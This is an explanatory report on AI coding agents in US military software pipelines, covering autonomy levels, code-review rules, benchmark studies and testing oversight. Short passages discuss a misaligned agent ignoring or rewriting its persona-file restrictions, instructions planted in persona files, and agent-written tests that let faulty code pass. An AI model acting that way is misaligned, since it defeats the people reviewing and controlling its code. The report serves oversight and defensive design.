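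### Chat and office agents on GenAI.mil

The best-known AI service in the department is GenAI.mil, a website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT followed on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are approved for impact level 5, so staff can't use them for classified information. The department planned the site for more than 3 million people, and more than 2 million used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

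Anthropic's Claude was also supposed to be on the site. The company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and uses connected with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded freedom to use the model for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. According to Vincent, a federal judge ruled in late August that these actions were "illegal and baseless". The working group's guide still lists Anthropic's coding agent among the tools that work with its templates.

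GenAI.mil is mostly for documents and questions. A developer could ask one of the models to write a function, then paste the answer into an editor, but the military version of ChatGPT centers on chat, files, projects and customized assistants.

The site also lets staff build their own agents for unclassified tasks, with little or no programming. Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, announced the feature in March. According to TechRadar, staff built more than 103,000 agents in less than five weeks and used them in about 25,000 sessions a day in total. The average agent therefore ran about once every four days, and people probably tried many of them only once. These agents do routine office work such as data entry. Their number is poor evidence about coding agents, because nothing connects them to a pipeline that builds military software.

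### What the Army has tried

An Army research team comes closer to a real pipeline, as its cloud supplier, AWS, describes in *Army R&D team uses agentic engineering to build secure, compliant code*. One agent checks code against 286 security configuration rules and produces a report for a person to review, which cut a three-week job to two or three hours. Another answers engineers' questions about program data. Despite the title, AWS does not describe agents writing the team's software, and the team is only exploring AI-assisted code review.

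AWS also advertises a 75% reduction in the time to deliver software, from 12 months to three. This is the time a program takes to get authorization, set up its environment and deploy a first version. Most of the saving seems to come from sharing an environment that already has an authority to operate, which would help even a team that uses no AI. But AWS expects engineers to write code in this unclassified environment and push it to classified systems. If the Army later lets an agent write code there, the agent's code will have a path into those systems.

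Green's database of acquisition law is a clearer example of agents writing software for the Army. Green was one of a few hundred soldiers and civilians in a pilot run by the offices of the Army's chief information officer and its acquisition chief. Participants had an accredited development environment and agents that could plan and carry out work, and they used these to improve their own organizations' routines. Green says the services were still introducing AI through simple chat interfaces at the time.

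### No public evidence from command systems

No public source shows a coding agent writing code for KRADOS, anything else Kessel Run has fielded, or any other US military command system.

The closest evidence from Kessel Run is a training course on June 3 and 4, 2026. Blumenstein reports in *Kessel Run goes hands on with AI to speed software delivery* that about 30 airmen and government civilians used AI to build applications from scratch and put them online within two days. Many had little or no experience with such tools. Jennifer McBee, Kessel Run's deputy division chief, described the goal as speeding up administrative work and said the training would help staff judge whether a vendor's schedule was realistic. Blumenstein doesn't suggest that any of the applications went to an air operations center.

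A course for government staff would reveal little about KRADOS. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Kessel Run handed its coding to vendors in 2025, so a coding agent that worked on KRADOS would most likely belong to a contractor.

The Army's new battlefield command system, Next Generation Command and Control, has even more contractors, with more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's modernization of command systems, said each application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. He did not discuss how the vendors write their code. Judging by what is normal in the software industry, at least one of them probably used coding agents in 2026.

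The working group's guide supports the same inference but doesn't confirm it. It describes AI as already entering the department's software work in editors, pipelines and coordinated groups of agents, but it doesn't name the programs using it, and it mentions Kessel Run only as an example of a software factory. Programs have little reason to publish which tools they use and some reason to keep that information private. The department's September 2026 instruction requires teams to record the models they use, so officials should have access to that information even if the public doesn't.

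### The six autonomy levels

The guide comes from the AI4SDLC (AI in the software development life cycle) working group. Its members come from military organizations, defense agencies, federally funded research centers, and approved companies and universities, according to the Department of War's *Work Group Membership Criteria*. The group assigns a level to each task rather than to a team or tool. A developer might ask an agent only for advice while rewriting a delicate function, then let the same agent propose routine tests.

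| Autonomy level | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, suggest | Give advice, without editing files or running commands | Reads it and decides independently |
| 1, draft | Draft code, text, plans or checklists | Reviews the draft and makes the changes by hand |
| 2, propose changes | Produce an exact set of edits and a plan for testing them | Reviews both and applies or rejects the edits |
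| 3, bounded execution | Run commands in an isolated environment, within limits set beforehand | Monitors the work, reviews the results and can undo them |
| 4, create a merge request | Submit a change to the repository with supporting evidence, but not merge it | Reviews the change and decides whether to merge it |
| 5, autonomous merge or deployment | Merge changes or put them into operation | Monitors the system and deals with exceptions |

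The working group recommends levels 1 and 2 for broad use. It advises most organizations against level 5, which requires formal governance and executive authorization. For deployment to an operational system, it allows at most level 4 and prefers that a person do the work.

A person approves the edits at both level 2 and level 4, and the main difference is how much that person already knows about the change. At level 2, a developer may have asked for it a few minutes earlier and have the faulty function open on the screen. At level 4, an agent may have made the change overnight, and the reviewer has to work out why anyone wanted it.

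The working group's suggestion of level 4 for routine updates to outside libraries looks too permissive after the XZ Utils case. The group suggests this level because such tasks are well defined. A person still decides whether to merge, and the agent's work gets extra attention if the update affects a security library or creates a licensing conflict. But the backdoored release of XZ Utils, a compression tool, would have looked like a routine update, and neither condition would obviously have applied.

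### Which levels give an agent indirect write access

Indirect write access starts when an agent's own account can submit changes to the repository. At levels 0 to 2, a developer adds the agent's work to the repository, and that developer and any colleague who must approve the merge decide what goes in. The agent's code may still reach the tanker planner, possibly unedited, but it arrives as the developer's change. Unless the team labels AI-generated code, the repository's history may not show that an agent wrote it.

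Level 3 depends on how well the team has isolated the agent. An agent that runs commands in a sealed copy of the tanker planner can't affect the real one until somebody takes its results out. But if the copy contains a password for the main repository, or can start the real pipeline, the agent can bypass that person.

At level 4 the agent clearly has indirect write access. Its account submits the change, and the person with merge authority decides whether it continues toward the operations center. At level 5, nobody approves individual changes. An executive authorized the arrangement in advance, probably without knowing what the agent would write. A change must still belong to four sets before it reaches the running service, but R, the set of changes that reviewers accept, no longer excludes anything. The tests and the deployment rules have to stop any harmful change, and if the agent also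 controls deployment, only the tests may be left.

| Autonomy level | Indirect write access | Whose approval the agent's code needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | None through the agent's own account | The developer who applies it, and usually a colleague who approves the merge |
| 3 | None if the isolation works | Whoever moves the results into the repository |
| 4 | Yes | The person with merge authority |
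| 5 | Yes | An executive, once and in advance |

At level 4, the person who approves the code may have read hardly any of it. In an example from the Department of War guide, a technical lead with full merge authority gives a team of agents a new feature to build. The agents analyze the requirements, write the code, plan the tests and review the security. The lead reads a summary, decides what to do about one security finding, and approves the result with one modification.

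The working group also wants approvals to go through the government's chain of oversight, not to the nearest technical reviewer, and it asks programs to specify which approvals need a government employee. Otherwise, under Kessel Run's vendor-managed model, the same company could oversee the agent, the developer who runs it and the reviewer.

An autonomy level also has no force unless the agent's account has matching permissions. The guide sets limits mainly through a persona file, a text file that defines the agent's role, its restrictions and when it must ask a person. The working group recommends strict wording ("you must not" instead of "try to avoid") and tests with deliberately bad input. This should help with an agent that makes honest mistakes. A misaligned AI might not follow the file, but an account without merge permission would prevent either kind of agent from merging code.

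The working group recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible, as with any automated account. It also warns that an attacker could plant instructions in a persona file, much as the intruder did with Amazon Q, and tells teams to restrict who can edit these files. The agent itself should not have edit access, because an agent that can change its own persona file can rewrite its own restrictions.

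### Advice for sensitive and secret systems

The guide advises teams working above impact level 2, the lowest, to stay at autonomy levels 0 and 1 until they have set up their rules and tested them on their own kinds of data. This advice applies to nearly all command software, usually including the unclassified copies that developers work on. A team that followed it would not give its agent indirect write access, because a developer would enter every change by hand.

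The advice is not binding. The guide appears on a Department of War site presented as a "playbook" offering "practical guidance", whereas the September 2026 instruction is department policy and has its own review rules for AI-generated code. A program that let an agent work at level 4 on a command system would go against the working group's recommendation, but that alone would not violate the instruction.

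The default is also meant to be temporary. The team has to establish and test its own governance, and the guide does not provide for an outside body to confirm when it is ready. The guide does require an update to the authority to operate if any of the agents' files or automated steps fall outside the authorization boundary. But a team that moves an agent from level 2 to level 4 by editing a file within the boundary may not need to ask the authorizing official. The scale could also change, since the working group is considering a new structure better suited to agents that run unattended.

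The department's buyers already wanted agents well beyond level 1. In their canceled call, they sought agents for impact level 5 that could complete several steps alone, including deployment. They may have expected teams to start cautiously and give the agents more freedom later. Still, a program that owns such a tool will face some pressure to use those abilities.

### The case for faster adoption

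Supporters say AI coding agents save time and money. Jeff Rodanski, who taught the Kessel Run course, said its participants built in two days what would have taken four to six months a few years earlier. Green estimates that a company would have charged $840,000 to $1.2 million for his legal database, hundreds of times what the AI usage cost. He concludes that the department could build nearly all its software itself if it bought models and agent tools for its own developers. Kessel Run, however, has moved away from building its own software.

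These claims are about small, new programs. The Kessel Run teams had a ready-made environment and on-site coaches, and neither they nor Green had to connect anything to a command system that other people already depended on. Agents speed up writing code the most, but writing code was not what slowed down the two-line time-zone fix.

The shortage of programmers is a stronger argument. *Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI* (Lavelle, 2025) describes an aviator on the P-8, a Navy patrol aircraft, who asked for a tool to plan flights against maneuvering submarines. Planning these flights takes up a couple of officers in a squadron every day. Buying software for it would cost millions and take years, so commanders keep assigning people to do it. An AI tool that let one person in the squadron write the program would free those officers for other work.

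Rodanski similarly said that one person can now play every role on a software team. That is very useful to a squadron with no programmers, but on a command system, separate roles also help prevent one person's misunderstanding from ending up in both the code and its tests.

Old code may be the best reason to use agents. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that military developers already use AI assistants to modernize decades-old programs, and an Air Force automation team considers itself the leader in this work. Air operations centers run old and new software side by side, and in some cases the people who understood the old software must have left long ago. An agent that can read all the old code and explain it would be useful even at level 0.

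In GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Software Official*, Kurt Jarvis, the technology chief of an Air Force software directorate, argues for using AI mainly to find and reuse trusted code the service already has, rather than to generate new code. His approach addresses the problem of duplicated code. The Department of War guide cites a study of more than 200 million lines of code by GitClear, a code-analysis company, which found more duplication in projects that used AI. If an agent has copied a fuel formula into six places, a developer who corrects it has to find all six. The study also found that AI use correlated with less human review, but this doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

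The working group supports adoption but warns that teams are adopting these tools faster than the department can set rules for them. Informal habits then become the standard, and the tool's default settings determine the autonomy level when nobody has chosen one. The group also worries that agents will produce more code than reviewers can read.

The guide's cautious default, which has developers copy an agent's changes by hand, adds little work to a small repair, since copying two corrected lines takes a minute. But when a team rewrites an old planning system, copying every draft by hand could use up much of the time the agent saved. The pressure to let agents submit their own changes will therefore probably be greatest for the oldest code, which has the fewest people left who can check it.

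## Review of AI-written code before it is merged

When an AI agent submits a change, somebody in the program has to decide whether to merge it. DoW's September 2026 software instruction, Instruction 8430.01, contains the rules for that decision. Before the merge, a program may check the change with tests, scanners, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer. These checks catch different kinds of errors, but all of them have trouble catching a fuel figure that is wrong but believable.

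### What Instruction 8430.01 requires

AI-generated code counts as "unverified input" under the instruction. Programmers normally use this sort of term for outside data that a program must check before using, such as text typed into a web form. The developers stay fully accountable for the code, which Harper took to mean that personnel "could be on the hook" if things go badly.

Each military service and defense agency must set up a review of AI-generated code in proportion to risk. At a minimum, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to "security- or safety-critical functionality". Under a separate rule, AI-generated code, including scripts and automated tests, must get the same or similar checks as human-written code. Before AI-generated code enters the codebase, it must be "explicitly reviewed" for security flaws, safety implications, logical errors, subtle bugs, intellectual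 property problems, license obligations and proper security controls.

Teams may use only approved AI tools, and officials must be able to audit their use. Teams must also train developers to recognize common flaws in AI-generated code.

### Who decides that a function is critical

The instruction's glossary does not define "security-critical" or "safety-critical". The heads of the services and agencies are responsible for the review, so they could publish lists of critical functions. But DoW tells them to delegate decisions "to the lowest practical level", so in many programs the development team will probably decide what is critical. A team that wants to release a change the same day has a reason to classify it as non-critical.

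Some programs could reuse their existing list of "mission critical" functions and components, which an older department policy requires them to protect according to how critical they are. But that list might include software that would injure nobody if it crashed, such as a tool that assembles the commander's morning briefing.

The adapter in the tanker-schedule example is a harder case. It copied each tanker's total fuel to the shared store and ignored the emergency reserve. It handles no passwords, encryption or user permissions, so it isn't security-critical in the usual sense. But engineers generally call a function safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure people, and the adapter should count because its failure could leave a damaged fighter without emergency fuel. A team that goes through its software one component at a time could miss this, because it would see a small program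 that copies numbers from one format to another. The danger arises when fighter planners use the number in a different application, which another team may maintain.

The team would do better to start from the data. It could list the figures that aircrews' lives depend on and treat every program that writes them as critical. In a planning suite, that might be most of the programs, so people would have to approve many changes.

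### Whether a tool can do the explicit review

If the team decides that the adapter isn't critical, all AI-generated code must still be explicitly reviewed. But the sentence that creates this requirement doesn't specify who must do the review.

One can argue for either reading. If a person had to review everything, DoW would have had little need for a separate rule requiring a person for critical changes. The instruction also tells programs to automate testing, scanning and compliance checks as far as practical. But ordinary scanners are bad at finding "logical errors" and "subtle bugs", so the list was presumably written with a more capable reviewer in mind. In September 2026 that could have been a person or an AI system.

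Requiring the same review for AI-written code as for human-written code doesn't settle the question either. If a team's members read each other's changes, someone must also read the agent's. But a team that already leaves its developers' changes to an AI reviewer could apparently do the same with the agent's. As more teams automate review, this rule will require less human review of AI-written code.

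A tool is probably enough to review code that isn't critical. The Department of War's nonbinding guide on agents is stricter and calls for a person to approve AI-generated work before it reaches production. It makes that person accountable for the work.

### What the checks can find

The table compares the checks on a password left in the code, an outside library with a publicly known flaw, and the missing fuel reserve.

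| Check | Password in the code | Library with a known flaw | Missing fuel reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only if a test expects the reserve to be subtracted |
| Scanners | Yes, usually | Yes, if they check libraries | No |
| Component list | No | Yes, when compared with a list of known flaws | No |
| Provenance record | No | Shows where the library came from | No |
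| AI reviewer | Probably | Sometimes | Possibly, if it finds and reads the store's specification |
| Human approval | Probably | Unlikely without a tool | Possibly, if the reviewer knows about the reserve |

### Automated tests

A test finds the faults its author thought of. If it inputs a total of 90,000 pounds and a reserve of 15,000 and checks for a result of 75,000, the faulty adapter fails. But if the agent that misread the specification also wrote the test, the test probably checks for 90,000, and the faulty adapter passes.

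The guide suggests several ways to judge AI-generated tests, including mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate errors in a program and counts how many the tests detect. This exposes tests that check nothing. It would not expose the agent's test, which checks the adapter quite precisely, but for the wrong behavior.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI-written code that passes functional tests is still insecure. They took 150 real security flaws and removed the code around each one at three scales (a function, a file and a large part of the program), which produced 450 tasks. Six leading AI models, working as coding agents, then wrote the missing code. Their instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Some hidden tests checked whether the code worked, and others attacked it.

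The agents' code worked on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attacks in only 25.1% of the tasks. In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a feature that imports archives and wrote 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because an uploaded file could make the program create any kind of object.

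Wu and colleagues chose hard cases and asked for exactly the code in which people had once made a security mistake, so these rates don't mean that three quarters of agents' ordinary code is insecure. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two of the other three models they retested gained more than 15 points. Any program could add such a sentence, but most of the code was still insecure with it.

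The kinds of problem the agents failed on matter more for the adapter than their overall failure rate. They did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of attempts were both working and secure, because a careful programmer adds those safeguards while writing the code. They did worst, at 0.7%, when the safeguard was a policy that nobody had stated, such as which information a program should withhold. An agent would have to infer a similar rule if the specification didn't say that the store's fuel figure must exclude the reserve.

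Old code may make this worse. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested five leading models on tasks in C and C++, two older programming languages, and every agent wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. This weakness is unfortunate because agents may be most useful for old planning software.

### Scanners and component lists

DoW requires programs to use both static analysis, which examines code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which runs the code on test inputs, sometimes including huge numbers of malformed ones. Together they find leaked passwords, dangerous patterns and crashes, quickly and on every change. A dynamic scanner might find that the adapter crashes when the tanker tool sends a word in place of a number, but neither kind of scanner can detect that 90,000 should be 75,000.

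Wu and colleagues found that many existing tests for the security flaws they studied only inspected the text of the code, and that a program could sometimes pass by containing the right comments. Their experts rewrote the tests to run the program instead.

An accurate component list, or software bill of materials, lets a program look up which of its applications contain the affected version of a library once someone publishes a flaw in it. Such a list would not have revealed the backdoor in the XZ Utils compression tools before Andres Freund published his discovery, but it would have saved a lot of searching afterward.

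Agents can also copy a library's code without including the library itself. Wu and colleagues had experts examine 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, along with its flaw. A component list shows the libraries that a program includes, but it wouldn't normally show one whose code an agent had rewritten into a new file. A later warning about that library therefore wouldn't lead anybody to the copy.

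For open-source components, DoW also requires programs to examine the people behind them, including who controls the project, how it reviews contributions, and the record of its main maintainers. Such a check would have raised questions about XZ Utils, which had depended on one unpaid volunteer. Jia Tan, the co-maintainer who later added the backdoor, might well have passed it on the strength of two years of mostly useful work.

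### What a provenance record proves

The pipeline creates a provenance record that lists the version of the source code and the tools used to build the package. It adds a fingerprint of the finished package, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and signs the record with a secret key. The operations center can compute the fingerprint again and check the signature. If the fingerprint matches and the signature is valid, nobody has altered the package since the pipeline built it.

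A record of this kind could have revealed that the released XZ Utils package contained code missing from the repository. It would have helped less with SolarWinds, because the attackers were inside the build system and could have let it sign the altered package.

The record for the tanker adapter would correctly show that the pipeline built the package from the approved source code, the agent's account submitted the change, and an authorized person merged it. It would not show whether the adapter subtracts the reserve. A valid signature identifies where the code came from, but a trusted source can still make a mistake or, like Tan, intend harm.

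Provenance is most useful after something has gone wrong. If one version of an AI model repeatedly made the same error, officials could use the required records of AI models to find the other software it was used on. But DoW doesn't require a label on each change, so they might have to search a whole application.

The record also covers only part of the software that runs in a command system. An article in War on the Rocks traces one such system through its open-source packages, the Linux operating system and suppliers' firmware, and argues that nobody at any of these layers records which code a person wrote and which an AI generated. As of February 2026, Anthropic was offering its coding tool free to up to 10,000 open-source maintainers. DoW can demand records from its own teams and contractors, but most of these volunteer maintainers have no contract with it.

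### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change, looks up related code and writes comments. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how many bugs such reviewers find. They collected 1,800 past changes, 1,000 from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large private codebases at one company. Each change contained a bug that people had found and fixed. Nobody told the AI reviewers that there was a bug. A review succeeded if one of its top five comments identified the bug.

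On the open-source changes, the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs and took about ten minutes and $3 per change. A model from the same family had found 47.7% five months earlier. The figure for people was 50% by design, because the researchers took half their sample from bugs that people had caught before the merge and half from bugs they had missed.

The result for the bugs that people missed is therefore more informative. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of them. Since people caught the other half of the bugs, people and AI together would catch 50% + (0.642 × 50%) = 82.1%. This is evidence against relying on human review alone. People also did worse than the AI reviewers on severe bugs, although they were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

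A military program should probably expect lower performance. On the company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the others took knowledge of the project, its other files, or how the program behaved when it ran. The adapter's error also takes such knowledge to find. The changed line copies a total into a field for fuel, which looks fine to a reviewer who doesn't know that the reserve should be subtracted before the figure reaches the store.

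The AI reviewers also sometimes accepted descriptions of code without checking them. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what it was supposed to do. Only 8% of the reviewers' steps involved running anything to check the code. If an agent described its edit as converting tanker fuel data to the store's format, an AI reviewer might confirm that the format was right and check nothing else.

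Other studies have found lower success rates. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report that the strongest systems caught about a third of known defects, and that Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, caught 8.1%. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI reviewers found about 40% of the issues that people had raised. The studies used different models and bugs, so a program's staff will have to test their own AI reviewer on the program's past mistakes to learn how well it performs, as Yang and colleagues recommend.

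Even a security review by the same model that wrote the code helps somewhat. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code with mathematically proven security flaws and recognized 70 as vulnerable.

### How many changes a person can review

Human reviewers can use knowledge that isn't in the code. A former refueling planner might look at the adapter and ask what happened to the reserve, but only if they have enough time to think about it.

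*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 changes at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told developers to double their output with AI. Ten months later, output had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 changes per active developer per month, and the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61. The total number of changes increased 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

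Suppose a military planning team of ten developers works at this pace, and four of them may approve changes. Over 21 working days a month, those four provide 84 reviewer-days. At the old rate of 212 changes a month, each would review 2.5 changes a day, and at the new rate of 443, each would review 5.3. If a careful review used to take 30 minutes and review time grows in proportion to the size of the change, a review would now take 30 × 61 ÷ 35 = 52 minutes.

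| Pace of work | Changes per reviewer per day | Hours of review per reviewer per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the company's push for AI | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| April 2026 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| If the number of changes doubles again | 10.5 | 9.2 |

The team, the 30 minutes and the second doubling are invented, and a command system may well change more slowly than a commercial product. But reviewers usually have other work. If these four can spare two hours a day, they have 23 minutes for each change at the April 2026 pace, less than half the time a careful review takes.

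The Department of War guide warns that if reviewers can't keep up, the person in the loop provides "compliance theater, not assurance". Carroll used the same phrase for some security assessments. The guide recommends monitoring the ratio of reviews to AI output, having another agent check the work before a person sees it, and setting targets for review speed. Those targets could just as easily encourage people to approve changes without reading them.

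At the company, the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews with a written human comment fell from about 39% of changes to 21%, and silent approvals, where a person approved the change without commenting, stayed at about half. A silent reviewer may have read the change and found nothing wrong, or may have approved it carelessly, and the record looks the same either way. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes in public GitHub projects received no review.

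The company's code did not obviously get worse, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found that merged changes by agents were not associated with more bugs than those by humans. These findings are evidence against the fear that lighter review quickly ruins software. But both studies count only faults that somebody noticed, and code that omits a fuel reserve could stay in use for months before anyone needed the reserve.

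At least one Navy organization reports much stricter review. In GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernization at the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division, estimates that teams reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production. At that rate, they review more than three pieces of code for each one they keep, which makes the shortage of time worse.

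So far, AI reviewers don't seem to save that time, so the bugs they find are a better reason to use them. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more changes, with 14% more comments on each. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) gave no sign that AI review had solved their problem with volume.

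Yang and colleagues conclude that AI can both write and review code without a person only when the changes are narrow and low-stakes. For consequential changes, they want AI reviewers to broaden the search for problems and an accountable person to make the final decision. They also advise spending more effort on large, mixed changes and less on small, uniform ones. This is sensible on average, but the adapter edit is a small change to one file, so a team that sorted its work by size would review it least.

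## Testing, authorization and control after the build

Suppose the reviewers accept the tanker adapter that ignores the fuel reserve. The pipeline builds and signs the package, which still has to get from the factory to an operations center on the secret network. Several groups could stop it on the way or remove it later, but most look at only some releases, and several would see no information about fuel.

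The table lists these checks in roughly the order the package would meet them. Programs differ, and some of the steps overlap.

| Check | Who decides | What they see | How often | Whether they can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | The program manager | Results compared with the specification | Automated tests every time, larger ones at intervals | Yes |
| Independent cyber testing | Government testers report, and the program decides on repairs | Ways to break in | At intervals | Not by themselves |
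| Operational testing | Testers report, and the service decides on fielding | Real users doing realistic missions | At intervals, if at all | Rarely |
| Transfer to the secret network | The staff of the transfer point | File type, signature, malware scans | Every package | Yes |
| Authorization | The authorizing official | Evidence about security | Under a cATO, at reviews and after major changes | Yes |
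| Acceptance by the unit | The center's commander and administrators | The software in use | Varies | Depends on how deployment works |
| Monitoring | Security staff and the program | Logs, alerts, crashes | Constantly | Only after the software is running |
| Rollback | Whoever runs the servers, usually with the program | A reported fault | After something goes wrong | It removes the code but not its effects |

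### Developmental testing

Developmental testing checks whether software meets its specification. Under the Department of War's September 2026 instruction, contractors and government engineers do it together, partly in controlled settings where they can trace the cause of a failure. Automated tests run on every release. Larger tests, in which several applications exchange data, need people and equipment, so acquisition programs run them less often.

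A larger test is probably the best remaining chance to catch the adapter's error. Engineers could connect copies of the tanker tool, the shared store and the fighter-planning tool, then enter a tanker with 90,000 pounds of fuel to give, including a 15,000-pound reserve. They will spot the mistake within a minute if they know that the fighter tool should show 75,000, but they will pass the adapter if their checklist only requires them to confirm that a fuel figure arrived.

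Under the instruction, programs are to treat testing as "continuous activities, not final gates". The team adds test findings to its list of work, ranks them and tracks them until it has fixed them. A finding doesn't automatically stop the release that contains the fault, although the program manager can hold back a release that fails. This is reasonable for a minor fault such as a map that loads slowly, but it relies on the team to recognize which faults are dangerous.

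### Independent cyber testing

Programs have to attack their own software regularly, including the pipeline, the code repositories and the scripts that configure servers. The instruction also requires periodic cyber tests by government testers independent of the developers, but it doesn't say how often. The testers look for ways into the system and judge how well it would withstand an attack, and the program decides what to repair. An authorizing official can restrict or withdraw the ATO after a bad report.

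Cyber testers could measure whether a coding agent's changes can reach an operations center, though they wouldn't normally check whether a fuel calculation is correct. A tester could take over the agent's account, submit harmless changes that resemble harmful ones, and count how many reach a test copy of the center. This would show how many such changes the reviewers, the pipeline and the deployment rules stop in practice. Without this test, a program's managers can only estimate that number from the written rules.

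### Operational testing

In an operational test, real users carry out realistic missions with the software, and testers judge whether the unit can do its job. Each military service has its own organization to run these tests. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, approves the test plans for programs on its oversight list, observes the tests and reports the results to Congress and the secretary of defense.

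Testers have influence over a missile or an aircraft because the law requires a test of combat readiness before mass production, as the watchdog group POGO points out. Software delivered in small pieces never reaches mass production, so there is no obvious point by which testers must give their verdict. DOT&E can refuse to approve a test plan, as it did once in fiscal year 2025, but this delays the test without delaying the software.

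The department responds by bringing testers into the pipeline. It tells them to plan tests early, observe development, and accept automated test results and data from running systems as evidence if they are realistic enough. Testers can then cover many more releases, but they depend more on tests that the developers or their agents wrote.

Even a proper operational test could miss the adapter's error. If one refueling in 200 needs the emergency reserve, a test with 60 refuelings has about a 26% chance of including at least one that does (1 − (199/200)^60). In the other 74% of tests, every fighter gets its fuel and nothing looks wrong. A tester who compared the tanker planner's screen with the fighter planner's would find the error in the first hour, so choosing what to compare helps more than adding missions.

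### What the testers found in the air operations centers

Block 20 is the set of upgrades that includes Kessel Run's planning suite. Department rules require a program like this to have a test strategy approved by DOT&E before it enters its main phase of development. The Air Force merged Block 20 with the older Increment 10.1 and let the combined program enter that phase in October 2021. In its report for fiscal year 2024, DOT&E wrote that there was still no approved strategy for Block 20 or for the system as a whole. One unresolved problem was how to divide the work between two Air Force test organizations.

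The software was already in use. According to DOT&E, the program releases a capability to the field, collects feedback from users and then refines the capability. Air Force testers watched two usability assessments at an operations center and a major exercise that used the suite. None of these events was designed or counted as an operational test. DOT&E thought that frequent observation might be enough to monitor progress and the evolving risk "imposed on the warfighters".

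The fiscal year 2025 report, published in March 2026, records some progress. DOT&E approved a test strategy in September 2025, almost four years after the program needed one. In May, it had written an early fielding report on Block 20 that set out its concerns about risk and testing. The Air Force held a planning event for future tests and analyzed which cyberattacks could harm the mission.

Block 20 had still not undergone an operational test, a cyber test that produced usable data, or a test of its software supply chain. In February 2025, testers attacked the older system at a center where Block 20 was also installed, but they again failed to collect the data they needed. This time DOT&E also blamed "inadequate program office support". For the fourth year in a row, it recommended testing the supply chain.

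The Air Force postponed the start of operational testing of Block 20 from late 2025 to early 2026 because the system wasn't mature enough, even though the center in Qatar had used the software for the full air tasking order since November 2022. The Air Force wants Block 20 to handle every kind of conflict before the test, and Qatar may not have needed that much from it. Still, a test now would be more useful to officers who rely on the software every day than one after the program has finished.

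The older system gets much more testing. The Air Force tests its periodic releases under plans that DOT&E has approved. Testing of release 24-09 lasted from October 2024 to April 2025, partly because the release was complex to install. A team that finished a release every 15 days would have produced about a dozen more in that time. This kind of testing is too slow for continuous delivery, and the newer, more frequently released software at the air operations centers has not had it.

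An unfavorable test result doesn't necessarily stop a release either. The Air Force's testers judged release 24-09 effective with limitations but "not suitable", a rating that covers matters such as reliability and whether people can operate and maintain the system. The Air Force fielded the release in the same fiscal year, though it may have fixed the worst problems first. Its testers found the next release suitable.

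The Air Force went further with another planning system, the Deliberate and Crisis Action Planning and Execution System, which helps planners decide which units, people and equipment to send to a crisis. In 2024, its testers departed from the approved plan and collected only surveys, from an unrepresentative group of users. DOT&E couldn't tell whether the system was effective, suitable or safe from cyberattack, but the Air Force approved full deployment that December. Although the program still issues new software every quarter, DOT&E took the system off its oversight list in July 2025, noting that development was stable and no major upgrades were coming.

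The Air Force is also adding a commercial suite, C2Core Air, to the air operations centers' older system until Block 20 is ready. The suite performs many of a center's main functions and was due for testing in early 2026. The centers will therefore have to connect a third body of code to the other two, with more adapters between them.

### Cuts at the testing office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to stop any work not required by law and to cut its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, an audit published on June 30, 2026, examined the results. The office had 126 authorized civilian positions before the order and 30 afterward. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* adds that 106 of the 126 were filled. By January 2026 the number of positions had risen to 45.

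The oversight list shrank too, from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office removed programs because they had finished testing, merged or ended, or because it decided they no longer needed oversight.

| | Civilian positions | Programs on the list | Programs per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 126 | 265 | 2.1 |
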